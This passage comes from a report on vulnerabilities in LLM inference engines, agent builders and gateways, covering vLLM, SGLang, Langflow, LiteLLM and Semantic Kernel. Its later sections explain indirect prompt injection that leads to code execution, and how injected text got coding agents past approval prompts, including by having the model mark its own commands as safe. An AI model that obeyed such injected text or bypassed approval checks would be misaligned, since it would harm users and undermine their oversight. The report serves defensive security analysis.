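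In this case the GPU was idle between steps, whereas a compute-heavy request usually delays others by keeping the GPU busy while they queue. The ninth client's request had added CPU work to each step. Zhao and colleagues examined an equivalent run with eBPF, a Linux facility for observing the operating system, and saw the operating system repeatedly take vLLM's engine core off the CPU. Each interruption delayed every client, because the engine core handles all their requests.

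The severity of the stall may depend partly on how many CPU cores the machine has to spare. An answer in the vLLM forum thread *Throughput drops and increased TTFT when running background automation executors* describes the engine core as a busy loop that needs CPU cores of its own and slows badly when other programs compete for them. Spare cores might make the stall milder, but they would not remove the work that a request adds inside the loop.

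Zhao and colleagues rightly argue that using a small model on a fast GPU rules out simple overload as the cause. But the small model also makes the slowdown ratio look dramatic. If a larger model normally took half a second to produce its first token, a wait of 18.8 seconds would be about 38 times the normal wait instead of about 1,550 times. A larger model also spends longer on the GPU at each step, so the same extra CPU work would take up a smaller share of the time. The mechanism should still exist with large models, but this experiment can't show how severe it would be.

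A CVE published on 26 May 2026 very probably covers this flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540 (GCVE-0-2026-9540)* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, describes a denial of service in the same version of vLLM, and its reporter also reported another GRIEF finding. The severity score is 5.3 because the raters judged the harm to availability to be low. That rating is hard to defend given 16 first tokens in 47 minutes. Rating the harm as high would have raised the score to 7.5.

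Red Hat describes the effect of *CVE-2026-9540* as "a temporary outage" and advises operators to let only trusted clients connect. That advice suits a company running vLLM for its own staff but doesn't protect one that sells access to a shared server, where the attacker may be a customer. In May, the maintainers had not yet accepted a proposed fix. By 25 November, Red Hat listed six of its product builds as fixed and 25 as affected, according to data that CIRCL reproduces.

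### A crash made of 53 acceptable events

GRIEF took about two minutes and fewer than 200 attempts to find a 53-event sequence that crashed SGLang. The sequence fills most of the cache, mixes prompts of different lengths, and sends requests for the base model and two adapters close together. When the researchers tried each of these conditions alone, SGLang handled it.

Together, the conditions briefly made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the set SGLang had loaded. The scheduler could then assemble a batch that exceeded the adapter limit, which failed an assertion and ended the server process. No single request was at fault, so checking requests individually would not have caught the problem.

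The crash is also hard to trace. SGLang processed further steps and unrelated requests before the assertion failed, and its log showed normal batches and successful replies until then. An operator who blocked the sender of the last request would probably block the wrong client. GRIEF avoids this problem by saving the whole timed sequence of requests, which crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds when replayed.

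NVD's *CVE-2026-10300 Detail* (2026) describes what is almost certainly the same flaw, a failed assertion in the adapter manager of the SGLang version that the researchers tested. It attributes the flaw to one request argument and does not mention timing, so a developer working from it might search for a malicious value that does not exist. The record rates the severity at 2.9 out of 10 and the attack as difficult. The difficulty rating is reasonable for an attacker working by hand, especially on a busy server where other users' traffic would disturb the timing, but less so for one with a fuzzer. The record also rates the harm to availability as low, although the failed assertion ends the process.

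INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), last modified in July, described the fix as awaiting acceptance. On 29 October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10300* still listed no fixed version and reported no evidence of exploitation. The flaw poses little risk to servers that do not offer adapters.

### Wrong answers, or ordinary rounding?

More than half of the findings in the paper's table concern corrupted state, which can change another user's answer without a crash or delay. Zhao and colleagues tested one of these flaws, CVE-2026-7141 in vLLM, using a larger, eight-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside an ordinary request and ten times beside a request that triggered the flaw.

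In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and another 15 from her own mother. The model gave the correct total, 87, every time the problem ran alone. When the problem ran alongside the triggering request, the model answered 63 every time, in fluent, well-formatted text that left out the first 24. In another problem, the model reached the right answer, 20, but kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. The scoring program recorded the last number it found, 40, so the answer was unfinished more than wrong.

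The official account of the flaw has since changed. In its original entry, VulDB (2026), the vulnerability database that assigned the CVE, attributed the flaw to vLLM's use of uninitialised memory. It labelled the flaw "critical" but scored it 5.6, and recommended a patch. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail* still recommended installing that patch. On 25 August, VulDB marked the CVE as disputed. According to the current record, as shown by GCVE (2026), the patch did not fix the issue, and an unnamed third party thinks that vLLM may have been working normally.

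The third party's explanation is rounding. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When vLLM groups requests differently, the GPU may do the arithmetic in a different order. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

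Some of the researchers' evidence fits this explanation better than they acknowledge. When they replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. If leftovers from the attacker's request had entered the victim's cache, different texts should probably have produced different errors. The identical answers are also hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' description of one symptom as a wrong value copied from another request. In the outfits problem, the good and bad answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". Either phrase is correct, so this could easily be the kind of near-tie that GRIEF is supposed to dismiss.

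There is evidence against rounding as well. The answers stayed correct when an ordinary request ran alongside, and according to the paper the maintainers had confirmed all seven findings of this type. But vLLM may have grouped the work differently for the ordinary request than for the triggering one, so this comparison does not rule out rounding. vLLM has a setting meant to keep answers the same however it groups requests. If the model still answered 63 with this setting on, rounding would be an unlikely cause. The evidence so far makes the flaw plausible but does not prove it.

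If the flaw is real, "denial of service" is the wrong name for it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* lists "information disclosure or denial of service" as the possible effects, which look like the standard consequences of uninitialised memory. Neither matches the experiment, in which the victim promptly received a wrong reply that contained nothing from the attacker's text. The nearest CVSS term is harm to integrity, which the raters scored as low.

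People notice an outage and can wait or go elsewhere, but a person who asked for the total to avoid doing the sum has no reason to doubt 63. An agent that orders supplies based on that answer will order too few. An operator who sorts advisories by effect could reasonably leave a brief outage until next month, but might not do the same for silent errors.

### How often such faults reach the bug tracker

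*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 929 bugs that users reported up to December 2024 in five engines, including vLLM, llama.cpp and TensorRT-LLM. Two people independently labelled half of the bugs and agreed almost perfectly on symptoms and causes.

Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms, but many happened during installation or while converting a model. Among the 664 bugs that appeared while the engine was starting up or serving a model, 45% had a symptom other than a crash, so tests that look only for crashes would miss them. These included 121 cases of unexpected output, 53 of abnormal performance and 30 hangs.

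Faults in sharing are much rarer in the data. The researchers traced 39 bugs to concurrency and 11 to cache management, together about 5% of the causes they recorded. In one of these bugs, concurrent requests in llama.cpp shared a value used to choose the next token, so they could disturb each other's output.

The true proportion is probably higher, because a user who receives a wrong answer is likely to blame the model rather than file a report. Liu and colleagues also excluded issues that were still open or had no useful discussion, and faults that appear only under certain timing are especially likely to be among them. GRIEF's results are biased in the opposite direction because its designers built it to find these faults, so its seven out of 13 is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them.

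### What operators can do

Fair scheduling is the standard way to keep users from crowding each other out. In its simplest form, the engine keeps a running total of the work it has done for each user and next serves the user with the lowest total. According to *Scheduling Fairness in Multi-Tenant LLM Inference* (tianpan.co, 2026), when two users both have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive is guaranteed to stay below a bound proportional to the largest request allowed. Reducing the maximum request size therefore tightens the bound. The totals are hard to keep accurate because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, though a predictor called Equinox cut the error in estimating length from roughly 80% to 33%.

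This should work well against somebody who only sends very long prompts. Zhao and colleagues argue that it would not have protected the eight clients, because a scheduling policy cannot act while the loop that runs it is off the CPU. Their claim may be slightly too strong, because the loop does run between interruptions, and a scheduler that measured CPU time could in principle pause the request responsible. A scheduler that counts only tokens would have no basis for pausing it.

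Per-user quotas have a similar weakness. They usually limit how many requests a user can send per minute or have running at once, and the ninth client never had more than one running. A quota on processing time would work better against this attack, but the engine processes each batch as a whole and would have to work out each user's share. For the SGLang crash, a quota would only make it harder for one client to produce the burst, and several honest customers could still produce it by accident.

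The vLLM maintainers advise giving each customer a separate engine, so that customers don't share a batch, cache or adapters. This is the most reliable of these defences and the most expensive. Engines on the same machine still need enough CPU cores to avoid slowing each other, and people who share a customer's engine can still interfere with each other. A cheaper compromise is to put public users and important customers on separate engines, and to serve adapters only from an engine whose loss the company can tolerate.

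Operators who have to share an engine should at least monitor it from outside. In the starvation test the server reported no errors, but a small test request sent every minute would have revealed the stall almost immediately. If that request asks a question with a known answer, it might occasionally catch corrupted output too, without any extra requests.

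## Langflow and LiteLLM: features that run commands, left open to the wrong users

The ninth client in the GRIEF experiment stalled a server with requests that its developers meant to allow. Other valid requests can run commands. Langflow, the visual builder for agents, has to run Python because users write Python to customise their workflows. LiteLLM, the gateway, has to start other programs because some of the tools models use are programs on the same machine. Both features are intentional, but in 2025 and 2026 the wrong people could reach them, sometimes anyone on the internet and sometimes anyone with a key.

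Developers can fix such a flaw by changing what the feature does, checking more strictly who may use it, or changing the default settings. Langflow's maintainers chose the second approach in March 2025, when they put one dangerous function behind a login, but in August 2026 attackers were using it again because a default setting let them past the login.

### A code checker that ran the code

Each component in a Langflow workflow is Python code that the user can edit, and Langflow has an endpoint that checks this code for errors. Before version 1.3.0, the endpoint required no login, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-3248. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) explains how the security company Horizon3.ai found that people could use the endpoint to run their own code without logging in.

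The checker extracted the import statements and function definitions from the code it received, then executed the definitions to see whether Python would accept them. Defining a function does not run its body, but Python immediately evaluates some expressions attached to the definition. Code that an attacker placed in those expressions ran with all the privileges of the Langflow server.

Python can parse code without executing it. A checker that only parsed code would miss some mistakes, but a stranger could not have used it to run anything. The maintainers instead left the checker as it was and required a login. Sunkavally considered the flaw patched because any logged-in user can run Python on the server "as a feature", and Langflow by design has no sandbox. Removing code execution from the checker would therefore not have stopped logged-in users from running code. Sunkavally also doubted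 four earlier Langflow CVEs because they seemed to assume that the attacker already had credentials or that the operator had turned logins off.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE, classified the flaw as missing authentication, and NIST added code injection. The 2025 fix addressed the missing authentication but not the code injection.

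Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 February 2025. The Langflow maintainers merged a fix on 5 March but did not release it until 31 March. For those 26 days, anyone who read the public code could see the flaw, but users had no fixed release to install. MITRE had not issued a CVE three weeks after Horizon3.ai asked for one, and VulnCheck then assigned one within a day. At the time, more than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet.

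### Public workflows and automatic logins

Operators can make a Langflow workflow public so that visitors can use it without an account, for example to chat with a support bot. In CVE-2026-33017, the endpoint behind this feature also let callers send their own workflow, including Python code, in place of the stored one, and Langflow ran it.

Corgea's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* reproduces the advisory, which compares the flaw with the one from 2025. Requiring a login fixed the earlier flaw but could not fix this one, because the endpoint is meant for people without accounts. The advisory recommended removing the option to send a replacement workflow, so that visitors could run only the one the owner had saved. That is a good fix because legitimate visitors needed only to send messages to the workflow, not code.

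Sources disagree about which Langflow version fixed the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* reported that version 1.8.1, released on 17 March 2026, contained the patches, and that attacks began about 20 hours after disclosure. But *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) lists versions before 1.9.0 as affected, and 1.9.0 came out on 14 April. CISA had given federal agencies until 8 April to address the flaw (GCVE, 2026). If 1.9.0 was the first safe release, agencies could have met the deadline only by shielding Langflow or switching it off.

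An attacker normally needed the identifier of a public workflow, which appears in any link its owner shares. On a default installation, the attacker could create a public workflow instead, because Langflow's automatic login was on. With automatic login on, one endpoint gives a superuser token to anyone who requests it.

CVE-2026-9198 also exploited automatic login. IBM, which backs Langflow and publishes security bulletins for it, describes an attacker who collects a superuser token and then sends code to the checker from 2025. The login the maintainers had added worked, but the server gave out the credentials for it. IBM scored the flaw 9.8. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected.

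A checker that only parsed code would have blocked this route, but it would not have protected these servers, because a superuser can write a workflow and run it. The main fault was having automatic login on by default. It is convenient on a developer's laptop that accepts no outside connections, but on a shared server it amounts to having no login. Limiting automatic login to connections from the same machine would probably have kept most of the convenience. The maintainers were warned more than four months before CISA reported attacks on CVE-2026-9198, when the March advisory described how an attacker could obtain the token.

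Any login to Langflow may allow code execution, so flaws that would be moderately serious in other software are worse in Langflow. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes one that let strangers read files on servers running versions older than 1.7.1, including the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone with that key can probably forge a login, which can lead to control of the server. CrowdSec advises operators to upgrade first and then replace the key, because upgrading does not change a stolen key.

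The maintainers have since begun to restrict what logged-in users can run, which has led to a new group of flaws. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* describes ways logged-in users can bypass the restrictions on custom Python components. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation, validation* describes weaknesses in how Langflow scans component code, including code written by its own AI assistant. According to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), CVE-2026-19295 allowed a logged-in user to get around the setting that disables custom components.

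In 2025, hardly anyone would have called these bugs vulnerabilities, because Langflow offered no guarantee that users could not run code. Operators can now forbid this, so any way around the restriction is a vulnerability. Some of the increase in Langflow CVEs therefore comes from a stronger security guarantee, which is an improvement. That change does not explain the flaws that attackers can exploit without logging in. Security NEXT describes one, CVE-2026-19286, in servers that publish an agent for other agents to call without logging in. Pentest-Tools' *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2* records another, CVE-2026-93674, which became public on 7 October 2026.

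### Connecting to a tool by starting a program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI applications to use outside tools. The application reaches each tool through a small program called an MCP server, which describes what the tool can do. If the server runs on another machine, the application connects to it over HTTP. In MCP's local mode, called stdio, the application starts the server on its own machine and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. The settings for a local connection therefore include a command, which the application runs to make the connection.

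This is reasonable on a laptop, where the person who chooses the command owns the machine. LiteLLM brought the same mode to a shared gateway, where anyone with access may be able to supply the command. The command runs on the company's server, which also holds the keys for every model provider.

LiteLLM allowed only administrators to save the settings for an MCP server, but two other endpoints let users preview a server before saving it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) explains that these endpoints accepted the full settings, including the command, and tried to connect to the server. They required a valid key but did not check the key holder's role, so an employee with the lowest level of access could run any command on the gateway. The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until 1.83.7.

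The preview was dangerous because it had to connect. Its developers may have thought it needed less protection because it stored nothing, and Langflow's checker rested on a similar assumption. Both endpoints let people try something before it took effect, but trying it was enough to run the code.

DepScope reproduces the LiteLLM advisory's account of the fix, which restricts both endpoints to administrators, the same restriction that applies to saving. This suits the fault because the feature was legitimate but its authorization was too weak. Administrators can still run any command on the gateway. A list of approved commands would limit the damage from a stolen administrator account, though someone would have to update it for every new tool.

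### How the key became unnecessary

At first, only people who held a key seemed able to exploit the preview flaw. That changed with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, the Python web framework that LiteLLM uses to handle requests.

An HTTP request gives the path of the page or function requested, such as a settings page, and separately names the website in its Host header. Starlette combined the two into a full address without checking that the header was well formed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), LiteLLM's advisory on the problem, explains that LiteLLM's login check took the path from this combined address. The code that chose which function to run used the original path. With a malformed header, the login check could therefore examine one path while the server acted on another. The bypass of vLLM's API key, published around the same time, also happened because two programs interpreted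 one request differently.

Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* reports that on 1 June 2026 the firm's researchers confirmed that the two flaws together let anyone who could connect to a company's LiteLLM gateway run code on it remotely. The preview flaw alone had been open only to the company's own key holders. Horizon3.ai scored the combination 10.0 and GitLab had scored the preview flaw alone 9.9, so an operator who ranks flaws by score would hardly have noticed the increase in possible attackers.

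Starlette 1.0.1 fixed the flaw in the framework by validating the header and ignoring malformed values, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*. For LiteLLM, Horizon3.ai recommends version 1.83.7 or later. But OSV lists 1.84.0 as the release that corrected LiteLLM's own login check, which also protects management functions other than the two previews. Operators would be safer treating 1.84.0 as the minimum.

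### From ordinary user to administrator

Restricting a feature to administrators works only if ordinary users cannot become administrators or act as them. LiteLLM had several flaws that let them do so.

The simplest flaw was CVE-2026-35029. The endpoint that changes the gateway's configuration checked that a user had logged in but not that the user was an administrator. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), a user could read files on the server, replace the administrator's username and password, or make the gateway load the user's own Python code. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.83.0 by requiring the administrator role. The advisory offers no workaround in the settings and suggests giving out fewer keys, which conflicts with the gateway's purpose of giving applications and employees access.

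The security company Check Point published its account of this flaw on 13 October 2026, together with CVE-2026-59823, which let any user redirect the gateway's requests to an outside server and collect the provider keys sent with them. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* notes that even accounts with read-only access could exploit the first flaw. ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine both advise running version 1.83.9 or later, which fixes both flaws. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck told Infosecurity Magazine that these were "familiar application security failures". He is right, and the description also fits the preview endpoints, since neither the flaws nor their exploitation depended on anything specific to language models.

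Even after these fixes, an ordinary user could still run code on the server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Obsidian Security did so by combining three flaws, first turning a default low-privilege account into an administrator's. Version 1.83.14, released on 2 May, completed the fixes. Operators who had upgraded only to 1.83.7 were therefore protecting the previews with a role that an ordinary user could still obtain.

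LiteLLM also lets privileged users write guardrails, which are filters on prompts and replies, in Python. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) reports that the test endpoint ran this code with safety checks, but the endpoints that put it into production did not apply the same checks. This is the reverse of the mistake in the MCP previews. The severity score is only 2.1, largely because the attacker already needs a privileged account. But if an ordinary user can become an administrator, that requirement offers much less protection, and the score understates the risk.

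CVE-2026-59822 was a flaw in LiteLLM's authentication. Some MCP servers have their own login, so LiteLLM could pass a caller's token on to them. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), when a caller's LiteLLM key failed the check, this feature could replace the failure with an empty identity and let the request continue. A stranger with an invented token could then list and use the gateway's MCP tools. The harm depends on which tools the operator has connected, since one that queries the customer database exposes far more than one that looks up the weather.

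According to CyberExperts, version 1.84.0 passes tokens on only when the target server is set up for it, and refuses the request when the gateway cannot tell which server is meant. This is the right fix because a login check should reject the caller when it meets an unexpected case. Removing the MCP tools or putting the gateway behind a firewall would have treated the whole feature as unsafe because of a small coding error.

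### What attackers did

CISA's KEV catalogue has several entries for Langflow, LiteLLM and similar programs. Rankiteo's *CISA adds Langflow Vulnerability to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* covers an older Langflow flaw that CISA added in May 2026, in which the server failed to check properly which website a browser's request came from. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* dates the preview flaw's entry to 8 June, with a deadline of 22 June for federal agencies. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a group of additions in September that included Kestra, a platform for automating workflows. The main entries for this kind of software are:

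| Added | Software and flaw | What an attacker could do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Run code through the checker without a login | NVD |
| 25 March 2026 | Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Run code through a public workflow | GCVE |
| May 2026 | Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | Run code by abusing requests from another website | Rankiteo |
| 8 June 2026 | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Run commands through the MCP previews | Help Net Security |
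| 4 August 2026 | Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | Run code after an automatic login | CrowdSec |
| 2 September 2026 | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | Use MCP tools with an invented token | eSecurity Planet |
| 2 September 2026 | Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 | Mislead login checks in programs built on it | eSecurity Planet |
| 2 September 2026 | Kestra, CVE-2026-49869 | Run commands on the server | eSecurity Planet |

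ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reports another Langflow entry, CVE-2026-55255, added in July. By 27 August, CrowdSec had counted six Langflow entries.

In September, CISA gave agencies three days to deal with the Kestra flaw on qualifying systems and two weeks to deal with the flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette. The deadlines probably differ because of how much control each flaw gives on its own, one of the criteria in CISA's June directive. An attacker who can run commands controls the server at once, while one who has only misled a login check needs further steps to get that control.

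A catalogue entry shows that an attack happened, but not how many there were or what the attackers wanted. Help Net Security found no public details of the attacks on the LiteLLM previews and no confirmation that the attackers had also used the Starlette flaw. The September listing does not show whether they did, because many other programs also use Starlette.

In SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*, Saeed Abbasi of Qualys said that attackers had used the 2025 Langflow flaw to install cryptocurrency miners and open reverse shells, which are connections that let an intruder run commands on the server. In August 2026, Microsoft documented break-ins involving LiteLLM, Kestra and RAGFlow, a program that lets models search documents. The intruders stole credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency, according to eSecurity Planet.

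Other figures measure attempts more than damage. CrowdSec saw 275 IP addresses send requests matching the Langflow file-reading flaw between 19 and 31 August, but a request does not show that the server was vulnerable. Wiz's report on 90 days of attacks on AI software used data from honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract intruders. The data is good evidence that attackers were looking for LiteLLM and MCP servers, but it does not show how many real ones they took over.

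The attempts continued into the autumn. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, another Langflow flaw that attackers could exploit without logging in, on 1 September. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw in mid-October.

Cryptocurrency mining is a nuisance that ends when the operator cleans the server, but stolen provider keys keep working until somebody cancels them, even if the operator has upgraded. An operator who finds that an exposed gateway or Langflow server ran a vulnerable version should therefore replace every credential on it, whether or not the logs show a break-in. Social media posts that Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) collected in November 2026 describe an attacker who got into a VulnCheck decoy through the Langflow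 code checker and went after AI provider keys. The maintainers had released the fix 19 months earlier.

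## Model output that reaches an interpreter

The attackers who broke into Langflow and LiteLLM sent code or commands directly to the servers. Prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a model through text it reads, can have the same result if the program around the model executes what the model writes.

### From a web page to a command

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the prices on a supplier's web page with last year's. The framework puts the page's text into the prompt with the user's question, the model writes Python code to do the comparison, and the framework runs it. If the page also contains an instruction to add a certain command to the code, the model may add it, and the framework will run that too.

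*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection because the malicious instructions arrive in outside material. In direct injection, the attacker adds them to the user's input or to the operator's standing instructions.

Programs other than Python can also execute model output, such as a shell that runs operating-system commands, a database that runs queries, or a template engine like the one SGLang used for chat templates.

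The problem dates back to the first agent frameworks. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2023-29374 in LangChain, one of the first popular frameworks. LangChain's component for maths questions had the model write an expression and then executed it as Python, so it would also run any other Python code the model wrote.

Developers cannot patch prompt injection out of a model the way they patch a program, because whether a model follows an injected instruction depends on the model, the wording and partly on chance. The code that executes the model's output, however, is an ordinary software defect. It treats text of unknown origin as instructions, the same mistake that causes SQL injection. If a program could not safely run whatever a stranger typed into a web form, it cannot safely run what a model writes after reading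 a stranger's text.

### A parser that evaluated what it read

vLLM had this defect even though a serving engine has no reason to run a model's output. A model writes a tool call as text, in a layout that varies between model families. vLLM's parsers pick out the tool's name and arguments and return them as structured data to the calling application, which then runs the tool.

Because the arguments arrive as text, the parser has to decide whether "5" is a number or a string. The parser for Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's family of coding models, used the type declared for each argument. If it did not recognise the type, it passed the text to eval(), a Python function that evaluates any expression. eval() turns text that looks like a list into a list, but it can also run function calls in the text, including ones that start other programs.

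The maintainers' advisory of 21 August 2025, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025), describes a flaw that let any authenticated user run code on the server by getting the model to pass that code as an argument in a tool call. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 as affected and 0.10.1.1, which also limited header size, as the fix. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting vllm package* (2025) credits Levi Gross with finding the flaw and assigns it the same weakness type as the pickle flaws.

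The attack worked only if the operator had turned on tool calling and chosen this parser, so most vLLM servers were probably safe. The attack also needed an argument whose type the parser did not recognise. Callers normally send the list of available tools with their request, so someone with direct access could probably define a tool with such an argument.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important rather than critical because the attacker needs valid credentials. But a vLLM server does not require an API key by default. Even if it did, an attacker without a key could have used indirect injection, because the application that reads the malicious page sends the request with its own key. That attack would have been harder, since the attacker could not choose the application's tools and would have needed one with an unrecognised type. Running the tools in a sandbox elsewhere would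 not have helped, because the code ran on the GPU server before the tool call reached the application.

Exactly a year later, the same mistake became public in Xinference, another program for serving models. Averlon's *CVE-2026-61539* describes how its parser for Llama 3 tool calls passed model output to eval(), and scores the flaw 10 because an attacker did not need to log in. Hatagale (2026) reports that versions up to 2.5.0 are affected and that 2.7.0 contains the fix. The parser gave eval() two empty tables of names, but this offered no protection because Python automatically adds its built-in functions to an empty table.

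### A search filter in Semantic Kernel

InMemoryVectorStore, a component of Microsoft's agent framework Semantic Kernel, holds documents in memory and finds the ones closest in meaning to a question. A filter can narrow the search, for example to hotels in one city.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory of 19 February 2026, which reports remote code execution through the filter in the Python version of Semantic Kernel. The maintainers fixed it in 1.39.4 and advised anyone who could not upgrade to avoid the component in production. The advisory mentions neither models nor prompts. In May, Microsoft (2026) showed that a single prompt to an agent could exploit the flaw. The prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent, a common harmless way to prove code execution. The researchers wrote that the agent "simply did what it was designed to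 do", which was to interpret language, choose a tool and pass parameters into code. An operator who read only the February advisory would have had to work out that anyone able to chat with the agent might reach the filter.

The patch linked from the advisory blocks filters from using certain dangerous attribute names. A blocklist like this prevents only attacks that someone has anticipated. A filter that accepted only comparisons, such as "city equals Paris", would be easier to trust.

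CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.9, compared with 8.8 for the vLLM parser. The component ratings differ only in scope, which records whether the harm can spread beyond the vulnerable program. In both cases, an attacker who can run any code on a server can usually spread the harm, so the difference in score is a weak guide to which flaw to fix first.

### Forty-one flaws out of 2,888

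Ma and colleagues built a dataset, LiLCVE, to separate flaws that attackers can exploit only through a model from other flaws in the same software. They searched three vulnerability databases for 230 open-source components listed on the bug-bounty platform huntr and found 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities. Five researchers independently traced how an attack on each vulnerability would proceed, then settled disagreements by discussion.

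A flaw counts as "LLM-in-the-loop" only if the model must do something during the attack. The model might generate code that runs, choose a tool or its arguments, or produce output that other code parses or displays. A malicious model file does not qualify, because the attack happens while the file is loading, before the model has generated anything.

Only 41 of the 2,888 flaws (1.4%) met the definition. Another 75 were in LLM software but did not involve the model's behaviour, and the researchers judged the remaining 2,772 unrelated to LLMs. The share is low partly because huntr's list includes general machine-learning software and the researchers left out doubtful cases. Still, only 11 of 1,229 flaws in an earlier dataset by some of the same researchers needed a model.

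The 41 flaws are unusually severe, with 51.2% rated critical. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for how far this share exceeds that of the comparison groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A high share is unsurprising, since these flaws typically lead to code execution and bounty hunters look for the worst ones.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI could repair the flaws. They combined five repair programs with four language models, making 20 set-ups, and gave each set-up one attempt per flaw. Two of the programs work only on Python and attempted fewer. A patch counted as a success if it blocked every test attack and kept the software's normal functions working. The tests replayed recorded malicious output instead of calling a model, so they measured only the surrounding code. Adding up the published results for all 20 set-ups gives these success rates:

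| What happens to the model's output | Flaws | Example | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs as code or as an expression | 20 | LangChain's maths component | 34% |
| Runs as a database query | 7 | LlamaIndex | 12% |
| Selects a tool or its arguments | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server | 10% |
| Appears on a page as HTML or similar | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT | 8% |
| Goes through a parser or dispatcher | 3 | vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser | 55% |

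On average, a set-up repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that involved the model, compared with 36.6% of the 75 that did not. Ma and colleagues conclude that flaws involving the model are harder to repair, but the evidence is modest. The best set-up, the repair program OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, had nearly the same success rate on both groups, fixing 22 of the 41 (54%) and 42 of the 75 (56%).

The gap they find also shrinks as their statistical analysis accounts for more factors. With no adjustment, the odds of a successful repair are 0.58 times as high for the 41 flaws. With every factor included, such as programming language and severity, the ratio rises to 0.78. That ratio would lower a 36.6% success rate to about 31%, roughly half the original gap, and the researchers report no margin of error for the ratio. The choice of model also matters more than the type of flaw. OpenHands fixed only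 three of the 41 with the older GPT-4o, so models newer than GPT-5.2-Codex would probably fix more than 22.

Among failed attempts that produced a patch, 72.3% either left an attack working or broke a normal function, but not both. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, the model wrote database queries that could also create files on the server. An AI-written patch rejected queries containing certain words, including "attach", so it also rejected harmless queries that used the word as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a feature of the SQLite database that blocks the dangerous action itself and still allows ordinary reading.

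In ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatting with models, the AI-written patch sanitized HTML on only one of the paths messages take to the screen. The developers instead sanitized the text at the point of display, which every message must pass through. vLLM's maintainers made the same kind of mistake as the AI when they removed memory addresses from only some error messages.

### Getting past the approval question

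Coding agents, which edit files and run tests on a developer's machine, have to run commands that a model writes. Lee and colleagues at KAIST studied eight of these agents in 2025. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and took apart the agents' code where they could. They assumed an attacker who either controlled files in the project or published text online that the agent might read.

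The study found 15 security issues. An attacker could use malicious text to run any command in five agents, and could steal files from anywhere on the machine in four. Neither attack needed the user's approval, but the user first had to have the agent read something, such as a web page.

Most of the agents asked for approval before running a command, so the researchers had to bypass that step. One agent kept its approval setting in a project file that it could edit without approval. Another let the model mark whether a command needed approval, so injected text could tell the model to mark it as safe. Several did not always detect that one line contained two commands, and one looked for an approved command anywhere in the line without checking which command would run. Except for letting the model judge its own commands, these are programming errors that would exist whatever model the agent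 used.

The researchers did not name the agents or give version numbers because disclosure was still under way, so readers cannot tell from the results which products are safe today. At the time of writing, two of the issues had fixes and CVE identifiers.

### Automated audits

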